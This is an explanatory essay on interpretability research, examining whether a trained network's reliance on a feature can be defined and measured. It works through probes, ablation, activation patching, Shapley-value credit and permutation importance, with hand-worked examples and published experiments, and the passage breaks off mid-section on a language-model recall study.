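# Whether the Feature a Trained Network Relies On Is Well Defined or Measurable

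## What it means for a network to rely on a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. A training procedure automatically adjusts the network's weights, the multipliers in this arithmetic, until the outputs score well on a large set of examples. Engineers can therefore know that a trained network does its task without knowing which properties of the input its success depends on. Researchers call such a property, for instance an object's colour or a word's part of speech, a feature.

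In one maze experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent is a network that receives a picture of a maze and outputs a move. Its designers rewarded it only for reaching a yellow line. Does this agent seek lines or yellow things?

In training, the target was always a yellow line, so its colour and its shape were equally good cues. A cue is a feature that helps predict the right answer or the rewarded action. An agent that steered by colour would have collected the same reward as one that steered by shape, and nobody could have told them apart by watching them train. They would differ only on inputs unlike those in training, such as mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. In those mazes the trained agent went to the gem, so it does not steer by shape alone. How much more this result shows depends on what "the agent relies on colour" means.

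### Four claims in one sentence

People use that sentence for at least four different claims:

- The target's colour is decodable: someone could work it out from the agent's activations.
- The moves depend on the colour in the input: recolour the target in the image and the agent moves differently.
- The moves depend on an internal encoding of colour: alter the activations that encode it, leave the image alone, and the agent moves differently.
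- The agent would go by colour in new situations, including ones nobody has tried.

Decodability is the weakest of these and the easiest to support. It requires a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations, that succeeds on inputs not used in its training. The claim also has to specify the kind of probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a complicated probe may compute the property itself, in which case its success shows only that the property is computable from the activations. A complicated enough classifier could even extract the target's colour from the raw pixels of a maze image.

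*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small hand-built network in which a probe can decode a feature from a unit that doesn't affect the output. The network adds three numbers. One unit in its middle layer holds the sum of the first two inputs, another holds the sum of all three, and the last holds a copy of the third input. The output is the value of the unit with the full sum. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. If the feature is the sum of the first two numbers, a probe can read it perfectly from the first unit. Changing the feature by replacing the input 2 with 6 changes the output to 13. But overwriting the 5 inside the network with any number leaves the output at 9, because that unit has a weight of zero in the final step.

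To show that an output depends on a feature of the input, a researcher needs pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, but does not need access to the network's internals. It is easy to recolour a line in a simulated maze, but hard to remove a cat's shape from a photograph while keeping its fur. The finding applies only to the kinds of inputs used in the pairs.

Testing whether a network depends on an internal encoding requires intervening on its activations. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding defines a network as using the information its activations carry about a property if reducing that information, while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, would make the output worse at the task. Her example concerns BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Suppose BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children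 ___ at us", and a researcher suspects that this is because the activations encode which nouns are singular. If BERT no longer prefers either verb after that information is erased, the result supports the suspicion. But the same activations may also encode the sentence's grammatical structure, and an erasure that damaged the structure would have a similar effect. The main difficulty is therefore reducing the information about one property while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged.

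Null results are also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that removing information may change nothing because a redundant copy, or another route through the network, preserves the behaviour. (Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient alone.) A poor probe score does not prove that information has no effect, since, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), information can influence the output before a linear probe can easily decode it. A positive result is not conclusive either, because a candidate internal feature might have the right causal effects through a spurious pathway, a worry that *Parasite Features* (2026) discusses.

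The claim about new situations goes further still. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which runs from associations, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can decode refusal from a layer, that shows an association. If altering the layer changes how often the model refuses, that shows an effect under the test conditions, but it leaves open what the model would do with a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. Someone who claims that the maze agent will go by colour in mazes nobody has built needs either tests across a wide range of new situations, or an account of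 the mechanism and a reason to expect it to operate there too.

### Five kinds of test

To probe the maze agent for colour, a researcher runs it on many images with targets of different colours, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the colour from them. The colours have to vary because, on the original training mazes, the classifier could score perfectly by always answering "yellow". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which an intervention should then confirm. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about probes that decode truthfulness from a language model, where mistaking decodable information for a cause of the model's behaviour could matter a good deal.

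Ablation replaces part of the activations and lets the rest of the computation continue. For example, one might set a single unit in the agent's middle layer to zero and check whether the agent still finds the line. There is no reason to think zero is a neutral value for a unit, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes about its own method, so researchers also insert the unit's average value or its value on another input. Ablation can target a feature instead of a unit. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a decodable property such as part of speech from BERT's activations to measure how much its word predictions depend on that property.

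Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with some of the saved activations in place of the new ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry the difference between the landmarks. The other prompt determines what the test measures. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model encodes the language. If the answer doesn't change, the copied activations may still matter in combination with others that the researcher left alone, so *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, is too quick to treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the information lies elsewhere.

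In a cue-conflict input, two cues that normally agree point to different answers. Examples are a maze containing a red line and a yellow gem, and a picture with the shape of a boat and the surface texture of a chair. Whether an image classifier answers "boat" or "chair" shows which cue prevails when the two disagree. Because the cues agreed throughout training, such inputs are unfamiliar to the network, so its behaviour on them can be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

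Cue suppression degrades one cue and keeps the others as intact as possible. For example, a researcher might compare a classifier's accuracy on greyscale photographs with its accuracy on the originals. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, prefer suppression to cue conflict because they hold that preferring a cue is different from relying on it. A classifier may follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is more conspicuous there, even though its ordinary accuracy depends on something else. Suppression is also imperfect, because few filters affect only one cue. Blurring a photograph to weaken its texture also softens the outlines.

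### Whether there is one fact to find

These tests can disagree about the same network, and people who accept every measurement can still differ over what the disagreement means.

On one view, reliance is a causal fact that tests measure more or less well. A trained network is a fixed calculation, and anyone with a copy can rerun it as often as they like with any number altered. In the network that adds three numbers, there is no doubt about which unit matters. On this view, larger networks are harder to take apart but not fundamentally different, so when two tests disagree, at least one has changed something it should have left alone, and better tests should agree. The view would also allow more general explanations. Harding's criteria tie a representation to a particular task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general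 and limits what they can explain. If some internal state encodes part of speech, it would be useful to establish that once rather than separately for every task.

A rival view starts from the difficulty of removing a feature. Most models need a value for every part of the input, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) discusses, so removing a feature means putting some value in its place. For the maze agent, the choice of replacement determines the result. If the replacement colour is drawn from the colours that targets had in training, the line stays yellow, because every target was yellow, and the measured reliance on colour is zero. If the line is painted red instead, the agent may behave quite differently, but it now faces an object that no training maze contained. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) explains that, for correlated features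 in general, replacing one independently of the rest creates unrealistic combinations, while a replacement that respects the correlations answers a different question.

On this view, "how far do the moves depend on colour?" has no answer until someone specifies the replacement and the set of inputs, and then the answer is objective. Joshi and colleagues make a related point with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. What a researcher can find out about a network likewise depends on the interactions available. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, a method that learns from those changes cannot separate the two inside the model.

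These views differ mainly on whether some replacements are correct regardless of the researcher's purpose. Someone who believes in the plain causal fact can accept that a zero, an average and a borrowed value all give different numbers, and still hold that one of the numbers is right. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) offers a candidate, the constant that harms performance least. This choice is meant to make the measurement reflect the loss of information and as little as possible of the extra damage that an odd value causes in later layers. The two sides would dispute whether least harm is the right standard or one more convention.

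A network may also have a definite structure without relying on any single feature. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers shaped the final stage of an image classifier to recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue when it is visible and by the ears otherwise. This rule is precise, but whether the classifier relies on the tongue or the ears varies from photograph to photograph. What a network detects also need not have an everyday name. A maze agent receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) concluded in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that it may detect its target through just one of them. "Yellow" and "line" would then both be poor descriptions of what it detects.

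Someone who holds that reliance is a plain causal fact can reply that the conditional rule, or the colour channel, is the fact to measure, and that the only mistake was leaving it off the list of candidates. That seems fair for the spaniel classifier. It is less clear what the reply would mean for a network in which many overlapping cues each contribute a little, in proportions that change from input to input, because a full statement of that rule might be about as long as a description of the network itself.

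## Two correlated cues, worked by hand

With only two overlapping cues, we can write out everything a classifier might do. Suppose it has to decide whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and it has two cues available, A and B. Each cue can point to "cat", point to "dog" or be blank. In the training pictures, half of which show cats, both cues always point to the right animal.

Here are four rules that the classifier might have learned, where "guess" means tossing a fair coin:

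- **A only:** answer as A indicates, and guess if A is blank.
- **B only:** answer as B indicates, and guess if B is blank.
- **B with backup:** answer as B indicates. If B is blank, answer as A indicates, and if both are blank, guess.
- **Both needed:** answer if both cues are present and agree. Otherwise guess.

All four rules get every training picture right, and so do many others. Two cues with three states each make nine possible inputs, and only two of them appear in training. On each of the other seven, a rule may answer "cat", answer "dog" or guess, so 3⁷ = 2,187 rules have a perfect training score.

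The table shows how the four rules behave on inputs that were not in the training data. The percentages are expected accuracy. When the cues conflict, there is no right answer, so the table lists the cue each rule follows.

| Rule | A and B conflict | A blank | B blank | Both blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | follows A | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| B only | follows B | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B with backup | follows B | 100% | 100% | 50% |
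| Both needed | guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A conflict test cannot distinguish "B only" from "B with backup", because both follow B when the cues conflict. Burgert and colleagues favoured suppression when testing image classifiers for shape and texture because a classifier can prefer a cue without relying on it.

Blanking one cue at a time separates those two rules, but "B with backup" stays at 100% accuracy whichever cue is blank. If reliance on a cue means the accuracy lost when that cue alone is blanked, this classifier relies on neither, yet it can only guess when both are gone. Some language models have internal components that similarly take over when researchers switch off another component. For "both needed", blanking either cue alone lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the two losses add up to 100 points, although the classifier was only 50 points better than chance.

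A classifier can follow the backup rule without being designed to. Suppose each cue is coded as +1 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and 0 for blank, and the classifier adds up the cues with a weight of 2 on B and 1 on A. It answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative, and it guesses if the total is zero. B outweighs A when the cues conflict, and A decides when B is blank. Any classifier that adds up evidence with unequal positive weights therefore has a backup, whether or not training required one.

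### When the cues disagree in one picture out of twenty

Now suppose A and B agree in only 95% of the training pictures. The effect depends on which cue is right in the remaining 5%.

If B is always right, "A only" scores 95% in training, "both needed" scores 97.5%, and "B only" and "B with backup" both score 100%. A classifier with a perfect score must therefore follow B when the cues conflict. Training does not determine what it does when a cue is blank, because no training picture had a blank cue. Every rule that follows B whenever both cues are present scores 100%, and there are 3⁵ = 243 such rules, one for each way of responding to the five inputs with a blank. More pictures of the same kind would not reduce that number, but pictures in which only B is blank would.

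If instead each cue is equally likely to be right when they disagree, all four rules score 97.5%. No rule that uses only these cues can do better, and training gives no reason to prefer any of the four.

Training also doesn't always find the rule with the best score. "A only" scores just five points lower, and if A is much easier for the network to detect than B, a training run could end with that rule. Whether it does depends on the training procedure, not only on the data.

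Statisticians use the term extrapolation for judgements about inputs that the data do not cover. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, describe it as straightforward for parametric models, whose form is fixed in advance except for a few numbers, and difficult for more flexible ones. The weighted sum above is parametric, so its response to a blank follows from its two weights. But the training data do not determine those weights. Because B is always right in training, any pair of weights gives a perfect training score as long as B's weight is positive and larger in size than A's. Weights of 2 on B and −1 on A meet this condition, but with B blank that classifier would call every cat a dog.

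### Dividing credit between two correlated numbers

Many cues vary by degree. Let x1 and x2 each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and let the model be f(x1, x2) = x1. The model ignores x2, yet one respectable method of dividing credit between the inputs gives about two-fifths of the credit to x2.

The method uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Players join a team one at a time, and each gets credit for what the team gains when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders of joining. Here the players are the input features, and the value v of a team is the share of the variance in the model's output that can be accounted for by knowing its features. *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects* (2020) describes this variance-based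 version and notes that the resulting Shapley values always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, even when the inputs are correlated.

With two features there are two orders of joining, so the share of x2 is

½ × [v(x2) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(x1 and x2) − v(x1)].

Without either input, we can't account for any of the variance, so v(nothing) = 0. Knowing x1 gives the output exactly, so v(x1) = 1 and v(x1 and x2) = 1. That leaves v(x2), which we can calculate in two ways.

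The conditional version, which some papers call observational, considers only the cases in which x2 actually has a given value. Because the correlation is 0.9, x1 averages 0.9 × x2 in those cases, and this is the best prediction of the output from x2 alone. The variance of that prediction is 0.9² = 0.81, out of a total of 1. The share of x2 is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0 = 0.405, and the share of x1 is ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 0.81) = 0.595.

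The interventional version sets x2 to t and draws x1 from its full range regardless of t. The average output is then 0 for every t, so it has no variance and v(x2) = 0. The share of x2 is 0 and the share of x1 is 1.

For correlation r, the conditional share of x2 is r²/2. It reaches 1/2 when the features are perfectly correlated, which agrees with a result in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) that perfectly correlated inputs always get equal shares.

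In the cat and dog classifier's original training pictures, A and B are perfectly correlated. The conditional method splits the credit evenly between them for all four rules, because it uses only the outputs on inputs that occur, and the rules give identical outputs there. The interventional method combines one picture's A with another picture's B, which creates inputs where the two cues conflict. It gives all the credit to A under "A only" and all the credit to B under "B only". It also gives all the credit to B under "B with backup", because it never blanks anything.

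Applying the Shapley method to blanks doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the winnings are the accuracy above chance when only some cues are present, either cue alone gives the full 50 points under "B with backup", but a single cue gives nothing under "both needed". The average is 25 points per cue in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a classifier that needs only one of the cues from one that needs both.

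### Faithful to the model or to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is right and the conditional one is a mistake. Their main example, in effect the "A only" rule, has two binary features that always match and a model that outputs the first. The conditional version gives the second feature half the credit, although changing it never changes the output.

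Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the model. In the world, one feature may cause another, or both may have a common cause, and the analyst may not know which. But the inputs certainly cause the output, because the program computes the output from them. To find the effect of an input, one should therefore set it by hand and leave the other inputs as they would otherwise have been. This affects SHAP, a widely used software package for explaining predictions. Its creators defined credit conditionally and used the interventional calculation as an approximation because it was easier. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional calculation was the correct one, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation made it worse.

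Their experiments add less than their argument does. For linear models, they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its average, and found that the interventional method came closer to this than the conditional one. But the interventional method gives exactly this formula for a linear model, and someone who thought that a correlated feature deserved some credit would not accept it as the true answer.

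Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think each version answers a legitimate question. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, then asked how much credit should go to body mass index, which the model had never received. The interventional credit was zero, but the conditional credit was not, because body mass index is correlated with the inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues point out that the conditional method can therefore reveal when a lender has left a sensitive feature out of its model but the other inputs stand in for it.

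They give one example for each side. In the first, a model predicts whether borrowers will default on loans, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by how much credit each feature received, then set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. In the second, biologists want to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. The researchers took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. This kind of model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and spreading the credit across the group brought back some of the ignored genes.

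The gene example shows less than it seems to, because the biologists are asking about biology, not about the model. When Chen and colleagues switched to a kind of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the interventional method also spread the credit. So biologists could fit a better model to study the biology, and still use the interventional method to describe what that model does. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about what a trained network relies on, at least when x2 has no influence on the output, because that question is about the network and not the world. The conditional share of 0.405 measures how well someone who knows x2 could predict the model's output, which is much closer to decodability than to reliance.

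A third option, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), makes the credit depend on why the features are correlated. For linear models, if x1 and x2 have a common cause, the credit matches the interventional version, since changing x2 in the world would leave x1 as it was. If each influences the other, the credit matches the conditional version. This approach suits questions about how the output would respond to a change in the world, but it requires causal knowledge that researchers seldom have. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still described the choice between the interventional and conditional versions as controversial, and computed both on US census data.

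### Inputs that could not occur

Drawing correlated features independently creates unrealistic combinations, here a large positive x1 with a large negative x2. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) makes this objection to a common measure of feature importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much the model's error grows. In a medical dataset that includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values produces records of pregnant men.

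They showed the effect on simulated data with ten features. They had chosen the coefficients, so they knew the correct ranking. Two features had a correlation of 0.9 and the rest were independent. Linear models ranked all ten correctly. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient.

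A simpler simulation shows why. The target was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 was correlated with x1 at 0.9 but had no effect on the target. Where there were data, the forests' predictions followed x1. Far from the data, where one input was high and the other low, each tree predicted an average from one of the regions with data, so the predictions also varied with x2. A hundred small neural networks trained on this kind of data went wrong differently. Their predictions diverged from one another more and more as the inputs moved away from the data.

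Hooker and Mentch call the shuffling scores misleading because they compare the scores with the process that generated the data. But the score for x2 accurately describes the trained forest, because the forest does respond to x2 on the shuffled inputs. Whether that counts as relying on x2 depends on whether anyone expects to use the forest on such inputs. The experiment with the networks is also relevant to the cat and dog classifier, since it shows what happens in practice when training does not determine a response. Each network has a definite response, but another network from the same procedure may well have a different one.

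One way to avoid unrealistic combinations is to shuffle x1 only among cases with similar values of x2. For the model f = x1, unrestricted shuffling changes the output by a mean square of 2. Restricted shuffling changes it by only 0.38, because x1 has a variance of just 0.19 once x2 is known. x2 scores zero under both kinds of shuffling because the output depends only on x1. A method can therefore account for the correlation without giving credit to an unused feature. The conditional Shapley method does give x2 credit, because it also counts the information x2 provides when x1 is unknown.

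But restricted shuffling understates the role of x1, and it does so more as the correlation grows. If the features are perfectly correlated, the score for x1 falls to zero, as the maze agent's measured reliance on colour did when every replacement was yellow. On the original cat and dog pictures, restricted shuffling would show no reliance on either cue for any of the four rules.

Another remedy is to remove the feature, train a new model without it and compare the errors. In the cat and dog case, classifiers trained on A alone and on B alone both score 100%. Neither cue matters by this test either, whichever rule the original classifier had learned, because the test measures whether the task needs the cue. The title of the final version of the work (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) includes the warning that variable importance "requires at least one more model", either of how the features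 vary together or of the task without one of them.

### The range across equally good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all the models that perform about equally well, rather than a single model. They define a model's reliance on a feature as its expected error after shuffling that feature divided by its expected error before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. They then take every model of a chosen type whose error exceeds that of a reference model by no more than a set amount, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them, a range they call model class reliance.

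The correlated pair shows how wide the range can be. In this example, the quantity to predict is x1 plus independent noise of variance 1, and the error is the mean squared difference between prediction and truth.

| Model | Error | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| ½x1 + ½x2 | 1.05 | 1.52 | 1.43 |
| 0.9x2 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 2.36 |

If an engineer accepts an error up to 20% above the best, the acceptable models include one that uses only x1 and one that uses only x2. The extra error from using only x2 is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between x1 and x2. At r = 0.9 the extra error is 0.19. At r = 0.99 it is 0.02, which an engineer might not notice, and with perfect correlation it is zero.

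Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants in American courts for their risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, but the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, were available. The researchers looked for models that predicted these scores with at most about 10% more error than their reference model. Among those models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. If some model in the collection relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, then race and sex matter at most moderately to the score, and the other three features matter more. That assumption is hard to check without seeing the formula. The two groups of features also aren't fully separate, since prior convictions partly reflect unequal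 arrest rates and may act as a proxy for race.

The shuffling in this definition is unrestricted, so the objection about unrealistic inputs applies to it. Fisher and colleagues knew this and proposed a conditional version, which counts only the information in a feature that the other features do not supply. Rudin has since gone further, co-writing *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026), which calls measures based on unrestricted shuffling flawed and develops conditional replacements.

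The range describes reliance across all good models of a given type, while a test of one model measures only that model's reliance. If the range is narrow and well above 1, any good model of that type must use the feature, so an engineer can infer that a particular good model uses it without examining that model. If the range is wide, the engineer has to measure the particular model's reliance, which is still definite for a given kind of shuffling. Fisher and colleagues could calculate the range for linear models and some more flexible kinds, but left neural networks as an open problem.

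## Information that can be read out but does not drive the output

Shuffling and blanking change a network's inputs and require no knowledge of its internals. To learn what a network computes before it produces an answer, researchers have to look at its activations. They usually start with a probe, because it takes little compute and doesn't change the network.

### Training and scoring a probe

To probe a language model for part of speech, a researcher trains a probe on the model's activations for sentences whose words people have labelled as nouns, verbs and so on, then tests it on new sentences. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each of a word's activations by a weight, adds up the results to get a score for each label, and chooses the label with the highest score. A multilayer probe is a small neural network, so it can also respond to combinations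 of activations, such as one being high while another is low.

A multilayer probe can do everything a linear probe can and more, so with enough examples it tends to decode more. But a powerful probe may also learn to produce the labels itself rather than read them from the network's representation. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, took the 45 part-of-speech labels from a standard collection of English text and randomly assigned one to each word in the vocabulary. For example, "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising the label for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

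They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with these results:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was 0.1 points better than the linear one at predicting parts of speech and 21.6 points better at memorising arbitrary labels. Which layer represents parts of speech better also depends on the measure. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

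A low selectivity score depends partly on the activations as well as the probe, because a probe can memorise labels word by word only if the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. A high score can also be misleading. Word frequency correlates with part of speech, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a probe that relied partly on frequency would do better on the real task but not on the control task, and would look selective.

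Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives only a lower limit on mutual information, so the best-performing probe gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. But BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, and by this measure the raw text is as good as any layer. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and say that the field needs a formal account of how easy information is to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one, based on how briefly the labels can be described given the activations.

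None of these measures shows whether the network uses the information. A linear probe with perfect selectivity could still be reading a unit that has no effect on the output, like the one that holds 5 in the network that adds three numbers.

### Properties that the task gives no reason to encode

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, gave an early demonstration that networks can encode information they do not need after ordinary training, and not only when idle units are built in by hand. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They tested whether the network's representation of a sentence encodes the tense of its main verb and whether its subject and object are singular or plural.

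For each property, they built a control dataset in which the property never varied. For tense, they kept the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell whether the second sentence followed from the first or contradicted it. They trained one group of networks on the control dataset and a comparison group on a random sample of the same size from the full data, where tense varies. Then they froze all the networks and trained probes with 200 hidden units to predict the property from the sentence representations, using separate sentences in which the property varied. The words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences did not carry it in its training sentences, so memorising words could not explain a high score.

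These probe accuracies are for one of the four network designs, which reads the sentence in both directions and averages the results. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Network trained where it varies | Network trained where it is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four designs and all three properties, the largest gap in favour of the comparison group was 2.6 points.

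Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which are lists of numbers for each word that an earlier training procedure had derived from large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and used the full training data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same design. The remaining accuracy still did not depend on whether the task required tense. With random vectors, the probe scored 63.1% on the networks trained only on the past tense and 63.8% on the comparison group.

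The control datasets probably included some examples in other tenses, since the automatic tense labels agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time. A synthetic experiment avoids that problem. The network's task was to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, after the first position, where it was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers made the network smaller, its accuracy on the task held steady but the probe's accuracy fell, which suggests that the network keeps irrelevant information partly because it has spare capacity.

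The design shows that training did not require the property, but not that the finished network ignores it. A network trained only on past-tense pairs might well change its answer when given a pair with mixed tenses, since its final layers receive the tense information. Testing whether the network uses the property requires intervening on its activations, as Elazar and colleagues did when they removed part-of-speech information from BERT's representations. The gap between encoding and use also occurs in image classifiers, which can carry decodable information about shape even when they classify by texture.

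*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) reports a similar result in three much larger models that answer questions about pictures. The models had to say in one word whether a picture contained, for example, a blue sphere. Linear probes on the activations recovered nearly everything about the scene with almost perfect accuracy, including the sphere's material and the colours of background objects, though the sphere's position was harder to recover. Some of this information could also be recovered from the scores the model gives to possible next words. The scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly carried information that affects the answer, such as noise in the image, but a longer list of top scores also carried the sphere's size and material. The material was not needed for this question, but a general-purpose model may be asked about it in a follow-up, so its training did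 favour encoding it.

### Reading and swapping the tokens of a network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied a probe and an intervention to the same network and found mismatches in both directions between the information that could be decoded and the information that affected the output. Their network is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and keeps a token, a list of 768 activations, for each patch. The tokens exchange information as they pass through 12 layers. The network computes its answer from an extra summary token, which belongs to no patch and collects information from the others. Huang and Chang trained the network on pictures of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it counted them perfectly on both training and test images.

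The intervention used a picture with two objects, A and B, and a copy with B deleted. The network outputs 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The intervention ran the network on the one-object picture but, at a chosen layer, replaced the token for A with the token for A from the two-object picture. In the middle layers this changed the output from 1 to 2, even though A is the same object in the same place in both pictures. The opposite swap changed the output from 2 to 1. In the final layers neither swap had any effect.

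The accuracy of a linear probe reading the total count from a single object token followed nearly the reverse pattern. It was low in the early layers and climbed through the middle ones, but it passed 90% only in the final layers, where swapping the token had no effect. The probe read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

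Swaps with more objects show that the information in the middle layers is incomplete. Huang and Chang transferred the tokens of two squares from a picture with three objects into a picture with only those squares. Doing this at layers 6 to 9 (of layers 0 to 11) raised the answer from 2 to 3. But transferring a rectangle's token from a three-object picture into a picture with the rectangle alone raised the answer only from 1 to 2, at layers 7 and 8, and never to 3. The token seems to carry a trace of the other objects but not the full count. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, all with one trained network.

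The finding about the final layers follows partly from the network's architecture. After the tokens exchange information for the last time, the summary token alone determines the answer, so an object token could contain anything without affecting it. In the few layers before that, the null result has a second possible explanation. The background tokens and the other objects' tokens also encode the count by then, so swapping one object's token leaves many copies of the old count in place. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* makes the general point that interventions of this kind miss causes when several are each sufficient alone. Swapping all the patch tokens at once would separate the two explanations for the layers where tokens can still exchange information.

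The low scores in the middle layers may also understate what a better probe could read there. The probes were linear and had to name the exact count. They trained on one token of each type from each of 750 images. That is fewer examples than there are numbers in a token, so a linear probe can fit them perfectly without learning anything general. The effect of the swaps doesn't depend on the probes. It shows that the middle-layer tokens contain something that differs between the two pictures and that later layers use, but not what that something is, because a swap transfers the whole token.

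*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that networks trained on strings of balanced brackets encode several decodable signals about the nesting, but that these signals have different causal roles, so each needs to be checked separately. Probes and interventions can also agree. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether features found by a probe drive a model's count of black stones by masking the tokens for one to five stones, and concluded that they do. However, masking a token hides everything about the stone, including information the probe did not read.

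### The right word behind a wrong answer

Wrong answers are useful test cases because the output visibly differs from the correct information. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave the small language model Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second, and then ask for the first. Filler text between the assignments and the question repeated the competing word 12 times. With 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler, the model gave the right word in only 20% of trials. In about two-thirds of its errors, it gave another of the roughly 50 candidate words.

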